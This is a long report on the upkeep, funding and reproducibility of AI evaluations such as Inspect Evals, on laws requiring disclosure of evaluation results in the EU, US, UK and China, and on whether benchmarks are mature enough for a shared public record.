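In a funding proposal for September to November 2025, Arcadia Impact reported that it had asked AISI to fund the equivalent of 3.0 full-time staff for this work, twice the previous level. The contract paid for only 1.2 because AISI's budget was tight and a new requirement to include value-added tax reduced the money further.

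| | Needed or requested | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Engineering hours (period not stated) | at least 68 | under 45 |
| Money for three months | about £90,000 | £53,000 |

The team aimed to answer each code contribution and fix most reported bugs within three days, and the 68 hours would have let it meet those targets in just over 80% of cases. The estimate excluded urgent requests and growth, though the number of users was rising. Arcadia Impact asked donors for $50,000 to cover the funding shortfall.

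It had an obvious interest in making the shortage look serious, and several contributors it quoted as evidence of the shortage praised the team's fast replies. But its description of users' problems came from eight staff at AISI and its American counterpart, who reported crashes, poorly configured tools and errors that produced no warning. Some users didn't trust the evaluations and ran their own checks first, so several organisations were repeating work that the collection was supposed to do once.

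The full budget works out at about £1,000 per evaluation for three months, or £4,000 a year:

£90,000 / 90 evaluations = £1,000

This probably overstates the cost of upkeep alone, since the money also covered adding new evaluations, making improvements and raising more funds. Upkeep also varies widely between evaluations. A set of multiple-choice questions may need little attention for months, while an agent test with its own simulated computer may need a lot. With 3.0 staff, each person would have had 30 evaluations, and the 1.2 staff that AISI paid for had 75 each.

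Donors provided the $50,000, which covered only three months and was a small sum for a collection that two governments used to test AI models. Two of the donors, the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, wrote that a larger funder should take over. Hobbhahn thought the project deserved hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

### From a shared collection to a register

Inspect Evals had more than 120 evaluations when it stopped accepting code for new ones on 8 May 2026. Its *About the Register* explains that maintaining quality and compatibility in a single package had become unsustainable.

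The evaluations were hard to keep compatible because they all shared one software package. Suppose one evaluation needs version 1 of a library and another needs version 2. If the maintainers pin both versions, a user can't install the two evaluations together. If they pin neither, a new release may break one of the evaluations or change its results.

Users wanted thorough quality checks, but requiring them for every submission discouraged contributors and took up the maintainers' time. The maintainers cite Helm, a tool for installing software on servers (unrelated to Stanford's HELM). Its shared collection of packages also grew too large, and the project moved to an index of packages that their authors keep elsewhere.

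People who write new evaluations now keep the code in their own public repositories and submit a short file to the register. The file points to one saved version of the code, which users download and install separately. Updating one evaluation can't break another, and changes to the code don't reach users until someone updates the file. The older evaluations remain in the shared package.

The change also gave much of the upkeep back to authors. They have to host the code, fix its bugs, specify the versions of any outside files and explain how they tested it. When they improve an evaluation, they must request an update to the register so that it points to the new version. Inspect Evals still automatically checks that the repository is public, the saved version exists and the entry isn't a duplicate. An AI model, Claude, checks that the code defines a real task with data and a way of scoring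 it, that the description is accurate and that there are no obvious security risks. The older guidelines on validity and scoring are now advisory, and an author can register an evaluation without showing that it reproduces a published score.

This was a reasonable choice for a team that couldn't check everything. Fixed versions should prevent one of the most common faults that Chu and colleagues found. But the register depends on authors who have little professional reason to do the remaining work. It also stores only a pointer to the code, so if an author deletes the repository, the entry may no longer lead users to it.

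### Can anyone replay the published claims?

A working test doesn't preserve the results people obtained with it. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, examined 124 evaluations in the shared package of a saved version of Inspect Evals from August 2026. For each, they tried to reconstruct a published conclusion, such as which model had won, from the evidence attached to it, without any new runs.

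They succeeded in 14 cases and stopped in the other 110. Seven of those 110 belonged to a separate random sample of ten. The reasons for the other 103 were:

| First obstacle | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Nothing reliably tied the published claim to its evidence | 47 |
| Results needed for a comparison were missing | 35 |
| The decisions of an AI or human judge were missing | 9 |
| Other gaps, such as an unclear claim or no rule for missing data | 12 |

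These 110 evaluations were not necessarily faulty. Many would run well, and Inspect Evals never promised to store the evidence for every source paper. Qin and Tong also applied strict rules about what counted as attached evidence, so a researcher might find more by writing to the original authors. The census covered the shared package at one point in time and did not include evaluations listed through the new register.

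Surviving evidence could settle some questions and leave others open. In a separate case, Qin and Tong used saved results from AgentDojo, a test of how often attackers can trick an agent. By the published method, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o-mini. Another documented but disputed way of counting the same attacks gave 32.0% and 19.7%, which reversed their order. Claude 3.5 was the safest of the three under both methods. The published ranking alone wouldn't have shown which part of it depended on the method.

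The managers of Inspect Evals had seen the need for saved results a year earlier. Abbas and colleagues proposed a shared database of trusted evaluation logs so organisations would not keep paying to reproduce the same numbers. Every Eval Ever now partly serves this purpose.

### Ways to reward the work

The easiest remedy is to make each version of a benchmark citable. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the sites hosting benchmark data give each dataset a DOI, a permanent identifier that researchers can cite. It also recommends a new version number whenever the data change and a named person to answer questions. A maintainer who corrected version 3 could then point to the papers that used it.

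Credit for a correction depends on users noticing that it exists, as one of Longjohn and colleagues' own examples shows. For years researchers used a set of German bank records in which the labels for several categories were mixed up, so that customers who rented their homes appeared as owners. The statistician Groemping worked out the correct labels from old papers and published a corrected dataset in 2019. Researchers could cite it, but many kept using the faulty original. Longjohn and colleagues suggest that hosting sites clearly document revisions and withdrawals.

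Some new benchmarks include rules for later changes. Under the plan for *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a test of software that detects harmful add-ons for AI agents, the version used in the paper stays frozen and any important change to the data requires a new release. This protects old scores from unannounced changes to the data, but someone still has to prepare the releases. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a test of mathematics for wireless communications, promises at least three years of upkeep from October 2025, with at least one update a year, and names the person mainly responsible. Users can hold the authors to this promise, but it is too early to know whether they will keep it.

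Publishing opportunities have improved too. NeurIPS has had a track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021, so researchers no longer have to present a new dataset as a minor part of another paper. The study by Brown and colleagues offers weak evidence that such outlets help. Among people who mainly published articles about software, those who always contributed code had an h-index 33% lower than those who never did. The gap was 63% among people who mainly published preprints. Seniority could also explain some of that difference.

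A conference track mostly rewards new benchmarks. A large repair can become a paper if it teaches other researchers something, as Buchanan and colleagues showed with Terminal-Bench, but their later repairs will be harder to publish. Every Eval Ever's offer of co-authorship has a similar limit, since one paper can reward people for joining the project but not for continuing to work on it.

Conferences can reward code that works at the time of publication. ICPR, a conference on pattern recognition, has offered a badge for reproducible research since 2016, and a special group of reviewers examines the code. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a lighter check in which reviewers rerun only the part that calculates the scores. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, a short script took about five minutes and a longer one took 45 minutes to an hour. Such checks would give a public record better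 starting material, but a badge awarded in 2026 is weak evidence that the code will still run in 2029.

Routine upkeep is easier to fund than to get academic credit for. A maintenance grant can fund a specific job, such as updating 90 evaluations after a library changes, and the funder can check whether the work was done. But short grants are a poor way to keep experienced staff, who need to know they will have a job after the money runs out. At Inspect Evals, some engineers worked on the project for only a few hours a week alongside other jobs, and the managers had to spend part of their time looking for the next grant.

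A permanent paid post avoids that problem and doesn't depend on whether anyone cites the work, but it costs the most. At the rate in Arcadia Impact's proposal, three full-time staff would cost about £360,000 a year. The register may have reduced the number of staff needed, since authors now maintain new evaluations themselves, but someone still has to maintain the 120 or so in the shared package.

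## Does any law require a public record of evaluations?

Several laws require organisations to test AI systems and report something about the tests, but none of the main ones requires anyone to put the results into a shared public database in a form that allows comparison. A law that made a public body run such a database could keep the results available more reliably than a company or a project on a short grant, because the body couldn't simply drop the database when its interests changed.

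Depending on the law, an organisation may have to report to a regulator, publish on its own website, or enter information in a shared database. The European Union's AI Act uses all three for different purposes.

### The European database of high-risk systems

The AI Act treats an AI system as "high-risk" if it serves certain purposes, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams or deciding who receives public benefits. Under *Article 49*, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must register it in an EU database before putting it on the market. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. Private companies that only use such a system don't have to register, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database.

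*Article 71* requires the Commission to set up and maintain the database, most of which must be public and readable by software. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

The database is a register of systems, and *Annex VIII* lists what a provider has to enter. The 13 items include the system's name, purpose, inputs and status, the countries where it is available, and any certificate from an outside assessor. There is no field for evaluation results.

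Some results should still become public, because providers also have to upload the instructions for use. Article 13 of the Act requires those instructions to state how accurate the system is and which metrics the provider used. A researcher could collect these figures from each set of instructions, but they may be hard to compare because providers can choose different metrics. One company might report how often its hiring tool agrees with human recruiters, and another how well its tool predicts job performance. Providers of policing and migration systems don't have to upload instructions at all.

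Public authorities have to add a summary of their assessment of how the system could affect people's rights. The summary describes expected harms, which could be useful to the people affected, but it doesn't have to include test scores.

Providers must keep their entries up to date, but neither Article 71 nor Annex VIII requires the Commission to preserve earlier versions. If a provider uploaded a new manual with a lower accuracy figure, the old figure could disappear.

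A missing entry in a register can mean several things, and the Act deals well with this common problem. A provider may decide that its system is not high-risk even though it serves one of the listed purposes, for example because it performs only a narrow task. The provider must still register the system and state which exemption it relies on. The Commission proposed dropping this duty. *A view from Brussels*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators feared a loophole. The proposal failed, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains, but legislators removed the field in which providers had to summarise their reasons for claiming the exemption. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but the public will see only that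 a company claims an exemption and on which legal ground.

### A duty to register in a database that isn't open

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

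The Omnibus did not change the date for Article 49, which is in a different part of the same chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* therefore lists the duty to register as formally applicable since 2 August 2026. But Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission does not expect to open the database until the second half of 2027. Read literally, the Act has required companies since August to register in a database they can't use. A company could reply that it has nothing to register, because the rules defining a high-risk system don't apply yet either.

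The European Commission already has what appears to be a trial version online. The site's *Deployments* page lists 22 uses of AI systems, including a "Top AI Candidate Selection Manager" belonging to "HRAIS DEPLOYER1". These look like dummy entries.

The finished database will probably start with a large gap, because most systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private employer could keep using an older hiring tool for years without its provider ever having to register it.

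### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for models that can perform many different tasks, such as GPT-6 and Claude. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation that includes the model's evaluation results, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations.

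For models with systemic risk, *Annex XI* requires a detailed description of the evaluations, including results, criteria, metrics and the method for finding the model's limitations. This is much closer to what a cumulative record needs than anything in the database of high-risk systems. But the annex doesn't set a common format, and the documents go only to authorities. Article 53 lets the Commission define calculation methods to make documentation comparable, and mentions computing and energy use in particular.

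The same article requires one standard public document, a summary of the content used to train the model, and the AI Office provides a template for it. The public gets no such standard document for the model's test results. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, see this as a deliberate design in which more sensitive information goes to a narrower audience under stronger confidentiality.

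Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and they must delete it as soon as they no longer need it. These limits are sensible, but they make a regulator poorly suited to keeping a lasting record. The AI Office can't collect results just because researchers might want them years later, and it may have to delete the ones it does collect.

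The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Outside experts, including Anka Reuel of the *Evaluation Cards* project, drafted it. A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter agrees to send the AI Office a Model Report before releasing a model with systemic risk. In the report, the company explains how it assessed the risks, including through evaluations, and why it considers them acceptable.

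The company also agrees to publish a summary of the report, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary only has to describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information. Under the Code's Transparency chapter, companies keep old versions of their model documentation for ten years after release, so the longest-lasting copy of an evaluation may be the developer's own.

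Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission how they do so. The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers above that revenue threshold must publish a report on their websites before or when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

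The law requires developers to publish something about their evaluations, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a summary is enough, developers can put it in an ordinary system card, and no state office collects the reports into one database. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, so developers can leave out their tests of accuracy or bias.

SB 53 handles secrecy better than many voluntary reports do. A company can remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

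New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. It would have preserved much of the metadata that is missing from published results, though it would not have created a public database. Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the act in December 2025, negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law. According to the compliance company GLACIS, the act takes effect in January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

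### Government inventories and Chinese filings

Governments also publish lists of the AI they use. An executive order of December 2020 required US federal agencies to make annual inventories, and Congress later put the requirement into law. The Defense Department and intelligence agencies are exempt. The White House budget office combines the agencies' entries into one public spreadsheet, which makes them easy to search and count. For uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, the form has included questions about whether the agency tested the system and whether anyone reviewed it independently. The answers show whether the system was tested, but not the results.

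Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard comes closer to requiring a public record of evaluations. Government policy, though not an act of Parliament, requires central departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that influence decisions about the public or interact directly with people. The records appear together on the government's website, and the template has a free-text field for the model's performance. One department can report a percentage and another can write that its tool performed well in a pilot, so readers can find the entries easily but often can't compare them.

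Lists of this kind depend on agencies to report their own tools. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported that state auditors had criticised New York City for relying on self-reporting. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. Both can be right, since a list can grow every year and still miss unreported tools.

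China has the most specific testing rules. Companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering them to the public. TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, describes the tests. A company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering risks such as banned political content and discrimination. It samples at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A national standard replaced this document in November 2025.

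The Chinese regulator therefore receives a pass rate for each model on roughly the same kind of test, but each company writes its own questions, so one company's 95% may not mean the same as another's. The authorities publish lists of approved services with the company's name and filing number, but not the pass rates. China's system shows that a government can demand specific evaluation results from every major developer without producing a public record of them.

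### The White House accord

In the United States, the most recent federal commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines implement an accord that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

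Outside audits could make developers' evaluations more reliable, but they would add to a public record only if the companies or their auditors published the findings. A voluntary agreement gives the public no legal right to see those findings.

### How a duty to publish can fail: New York City

Since July 2023, under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or employees have had to get an independent bias audit every year and notify applicants that they use the tool. They must also publish a summary of the audit, but the law leaves each employer to do so on its own website.

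The main statistic in an audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that accepts or rejects applicants:

selection rate = applicants selected / applicants assessed

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. A longstanding US guideline, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as possible evidence of discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio.

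Very few audits appeared at first. About two months after New York City's law took effect, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported public results from five companies, found through searches and tips from lawyers and auditors.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a larger and more systematic search. Researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

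These figures can't show how many employers broke the law, which is the problem the study's title refers to. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its site might not use such a tool, might use one but consider it exempt, or might be ignoring the law. Nobody outside the companies knew how many of the 391 employers the law covered. The 18 audits would mean 18% compliance if it covered 100 of them, but 90% if it covered only 20.

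The audits that did exist were also hard to use. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that job seekers couldn't be expected to find or use them. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) had to collect the audits before they could analyse them as a whole in *Auditing the Audits*. Under the city's rules, an employer can take an audit down six months after last using the tool.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found 17 potential violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the 17 may turn out to be lawful,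 but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on the city's checks.

According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The students had run into the same problem two years earlier, and the regulator had not solved it. DCI Consulting reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Better enforcement should bring more audits online, but they would still be scattered across employers' websites.

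### What each kind of disclosure does

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Who must file | Evaluation results? | Public? | Comparable format? | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk systems | Providers; public authorities that use the systems | No field, but manuals state accuracy | Mostly, once it opens | Yes for basic facts, no for accuracy | European Commission |
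| EU documentation for general-purpose models | Providers, with some open-source exemptions | Yes | No | No common format for results | The provider; authorities on request |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Yes, in Model Reports | Summary, if necessary | No | The company and the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Summaries, for catastrophic risks | Yes, with redactions | No | Each company |
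| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Summaries, much as in California | Yes, with redactions | No | Each company |
| US federal inventories | Most federal agencies | Whether tests took place | Yes | Yes, but without scores | Agencies and the White House budget office |
| UK transparency standard | Central government departments | Performance, in free text | Yes | Partly | UK government |
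| China's generative AI filings | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | Yes | Only a list of services | Partly, for the regulator | Chinese authorities |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies | No public filing duty | No legal right of access | No | Companies and their auditors |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using covered hiring tools | Yes, for bias | Yes, if people can find them | Partly | Each employer |

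Suppose a developer finds that its hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.7 for women. If the developer reports this to a regulator in confidence, an official can ask questions and demand changes, and the developer has less reason to hide an embarrassing result. But customers and researchers learn nothing, and nobody outside the agency can tell whether the official acted.

Anyone can read a result that the developer publishes on its own website, but they first have to know it exists, and the developer can later edit the page or take it down. Someone who wants to compare 50 tools has to find 50 pages and check whether they all use the same groups and definitions. If a website has no result, a reader can't tell whether the developer ran no test, kept a bad result private or had no duty to publish.

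With a common database, readers need only one search. The custodian can date each entry, preserve old versions and require the same fields from everyone. Missing entries are easier to notice, especially if organisations that claim an exemption have to register the claim, as the EU requires. If New York had done the same, the students could have distinguished employers that claimed to be exempt from those that had filed nothing. An employer could still have broken the law by not filing, but the city would have had a list to start from.

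Putting results in a public database doesn't by itself make them correct or comparable. A shared template helps little if people can write anything in it, as they can in the performance field of Britain's standard. A database also needs staff to check entries. When the city had to check websites, it found only one problem among 32 companies.

### The case for mandatory deposit

The best argument for a legal duty is that it applies to every competitor at once. A company that voluntarily publishes its bad results gives its rivals an advantage, even if the whole industry would benefit from a complete record. If every company must deposit its results, none looks worse merely for being honest.

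A legal duty to record evaluations publicly could also reveal results that developers would otherwise leave out of their reports. It would work best if developers had to register each planned test before knowing the outcome, as the sponsors of many clinical trials do. The database would then list the test even if the developer preferred not to discuss it.

The largest developers must already do much of the work that a public record would need. Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to document their evaluation methods and results for the authorities. Entering the less sensitive parts in a public database would take some extra work, mainly to put them into a common format, but no new testing.

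A public custodian would also be less likely than a company to lose interest, but a legal duty would not guarantee that the record is kept up. The EU's database will open at least eleven months after the date originally set for registration, and legislators have removed fields from its forms. A future government could cut the budget or repeal the law. An open licence and regular public copies would still be necessary, as the survival of the data from Papers with Code showed.

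### Cost and secrecy

The cost to a large developer would be small compared with the cost of training a model, but it could burden a start-up. A revenue threshold like California's is one way to avoid this, though it would leave small developers' models out of the record. That omission is reasonable if the main aim is to track the most capable systems, but it would be a problem for studying hiring tools.

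The government's costs would depend on how much it checked. Arcadia Impact's funding request for Inspect Evals comes to about £120,000 a year per staff member, so an office of ten would cost roughly £1.2 million a year, which a national government or the EU could afford. Ten people could keep the database running and investigate suspicious entries, but they couldn't rerun every expensive agent test.

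Secrecy is harder to deal with. A law could protect secret questions and dangerous answers by requiring companies to publish only the score, settings and date, and it could let them delay releasing other sensitive details.

Companies would have an incentive to label too much as secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that exaggerated trade secrecy claims can already interfere with the AI Act's transparency duties. California's rule that companies must describe and justify what they remove would help, because readers of the entry would at least know that something is missing. An official with access to the full version would still have to check some of the claims, or companies could justify removing almost anything.

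### Tests that make the developer look good

A mandatory database could fill up with flattering results. Developers can pick tests on which their models do well if the law lets them choose, and requiring them to submit every result gives them a reason to stop running tests that might embarrass them. The second problem is worse, because a company that doesn't test for a dangerous ability may not find out about it until someone misuses the model.

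It would also be hard to define "every result". Developers test a model many times during training, and most of those runs would interest nobody. A narrower rule could cover any evaluation that a company cites to the public, customers or regulators, or relies on when it decides to release a model. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to deposit its 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 together with the harness and settings that produced it. The company could still choose which results to advertise, as long as it deposited these details for each one.

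That rule would not reveal tests that a developer ran and never mentioned. A regulator could add a short list of compulsory tests, or pay outsiders to run some. Compulsory tests make it harder for developers to choose which results to report, but encourage them to train for those tests, so the regulator would need to keep some questions secret and replace them often.

### Rules that freeze poor measures

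Local Law 144 shows the danger of requiring a particular measure. The impact ratio measures whether a tool selects some groups less often than others, but not whether it chooses good employees. A tool that picked applicants at random would usually get close to the ideal ratio of 1.

The ratio can also hide a problem at one employer. The city's rules let an employer rely on an audit that combines data from several users of the same tool, provided that it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose two employers each assess 100 men and 100 women:

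| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Second employer | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Combined | 60 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 0.83 |

Both employers could post the combined figure of 0.83, which is above the four-fifths guideline, even though the second employer selects women half as often as men.

For the most capable models, the main difficulty is that benchmarks can become outdated faster than laws change. Legislators treated the Digital Omnibus as urgent, yet it took about eight months to become law, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to July 2026. Leading models saturated ARC-AGI-3 in less than five months. If a law had named that benchmark in July, developers would still have had to report a nearly useless number by the end of the year. Many measures of safety are also not settled enough to write into law.

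A legislature could avoid much of this by requiring each score to come with its date and the metadata needed to interpret it, while leaving the choice of tests to a body that can revise it quickly. Those required fields would remain useful after a particular test became obsolete. Legislators would still have to decide who chooses the tests and how to keep developers from controlling that choice.

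## Is the field too young for a shared record?

A shared record could keep a poor test in use even if no law requires the test. Once a database lists every model's score, people can easily rank models by those scores, and developers have a reason to keep raising them. If researchers don't yet know what many of their tests measure, they might do better to fix the tests before building the record.

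### The case for waiting

A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them down with a keyword search and an AI model, and had 29 experts review those that remained.

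Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark should measure. But the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, often for benchmarks of alignment, where a term such as "harmlessness" can mean many things. That leaves about 41% of the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition:

0.782 × (1 − 0.478) = 0.41

Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and that evidence could be just the authors' own argument that their design reflected what users want. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

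These percentages are rough. Two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the review left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. But the underlying problem is easy to see in particular tests, such as AIME, a school mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark. AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on AIME and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

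Better statistics don't always settle what a test measures. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure anything distinct from general ability. Zhu compared 96 configurations of leading models on these four and eight other benchmarks, using two accepted methods:

- The structural method looks for benchmarks whose scores vary together in a way that overall ability doesn't explain. The economic benchmarks did not form such a group.
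- The predictive method estimates a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the others. Using several underlying abilities predicted economic scores slightly better than using one, but this advantage reversed when Zhu switched to a different family of prediction methods.

A buyer therefore gets a different answer from each method on whether the economic benchmarks should have their own column in a ranking.

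Tests also wear out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' reports and highly cited papers. For each one, they compared the best model's score with the fifth best:

saturation index = e^−(gap / standard error of the gap)²

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the team calls high saturation. The share with high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, although the trend was not statistically significant. Older benchmarks and smaller ones tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks had private questions, too few to show much.

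The figure of 29 depends heavily on the team's decision to use the square root of the number of questions when calculating the standard error, which they did to stop very large tests from dominating the results. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth best scores 85%. Treating the 400 questions as 20 gives a standard error of 10.4 points and an index of 0.79, which counts as high saturation. Using all 400 gives a standard error of 2.3 points and an index of 0.01, which is almost no saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues tried using the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. Their study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are most saturated than about how many are saturated. The index also doesn't distinguish between a test that models have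 mastered and one on which they are all stuck at the same low score.

Any claim about saturation also needs a date. In February 2026, Akhtar and colleagues cited ARC-AGI as a benchmark that had resisted saturation. By November, ARC Prize listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5% on the first version of the test and above 90% on the second.

AI scores rose faster on the third version. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, reports that people could solve every game, while leading AI systems scored below 1% in March. OpenAI's GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September, though its best score on the standard setup was much lower. GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November. The first version, which appeared in 2019, had remained useful for about five years.

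The task had changed as well. The first two versions showed a few examples of a pattern in a colored grid and asked for the missing grid. The third replaced these puzzles with games the system has to play. A standard record designed around the first version would have needed fields for the puzzle and the answer, but not for the number of actions an agent takes or the notes it carries forward.

The strongest argument for waiting is that a shared record may be a poor use of scarce effort now. Agreeing on a standard and persuading people to use it take time. By the time they adopt it, the tests it was designed for may no longer be useful, and people who have invested in the old format will resist changing it. Their comparisons will also look more trustworthy than they are, because a neat database hides disagreement about what the scores mean.

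### Recording a result without agreeing on its meaning

Researchers can record a model's answer to a question without deciding whether the test measures reasoning. Keeping the answers can even help them find out later that the test doesn't.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), the paper on OpenEval, gives an example from Task 15 of the bAbI benchmark, which is meant to test simple deduction. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The paper used many models' stored results to group questions that the same models tended to get right. The groups closely matched the answers: all 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The choice of animal shouldn't matter to a model that is purely deducing the answer,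 so some models apparently did better on certain questions because they tended to name certain animals.

The same paper also uses stored results to find weak questions, by correlating models' scores on each question with their scores on the rest of the test. A good question has a clearly positive correlation, because stronger models get it right more often. Some MMLU questions had correlations close to zero or negative, which may mean that the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong.

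Neither discovery would have been possible from average scores alone. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, ran into this problem with Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which displayed one overall score for a collection of reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. Kearns went back to the raw files and calculated separate scores on 19 tasks for 4,395 models. Earlier studies had found a single "general ability" behind models' scores. Kearns found that this ability was largely a stand-in for the models' size, and that accounting for size separately gave better predictions on new tasks.

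Kearns did this work after the leaderboard had closed. Its creators had cited outdated tests as a reason for closing it, but the results from those tests still helped to answer a question about validity.

A record does need some agreement on what to write down. Batzner and colleagues gathered formal comments on the Every Eval Ever schema from about 40 researchers and informal ones from about 110. They added a field only if somebody already reported the information, most contributors thought it necessary, and they expected others to be able to supply it. These rules are sensible, but they favor current practice. If a setting that nobody reports today turns out to matter in 2028, the results from 2026 will probably lack it. Saving the full logs would reduce this risk, since a log may contain details that nobody thought important at the time.

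### Changing the format later

A standard can change over time. Every Eval Ever numbers each version of its schema, so it can add fields for agents or reasoning models without rewriting old records. An entry from 2021 can leave the new fields blank, and software can still read it.

An entry usually describes one model taking one test, and changing that is much harder than adding a field to the entry. If five agents from three companies complete a task together, the score doesn't belong to any single model. Future maintainers may need a different kind of entry for such results. Software written for the old kind would then need updating, which would be a nuisance, but the old results would remain intact.

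A more serious worry is that a record will keep poor tests in use for longer, although they already stay in use for a long time without one. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, RealToxicityPrompts could no longer distinguish between versions of GPT by 2023, but researchers still used it widely after 2024. A record's custodian could reduce the problem by removing tests that no longer distinguish between models from rankings while keeping their results available.

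### Which old results stay useful?

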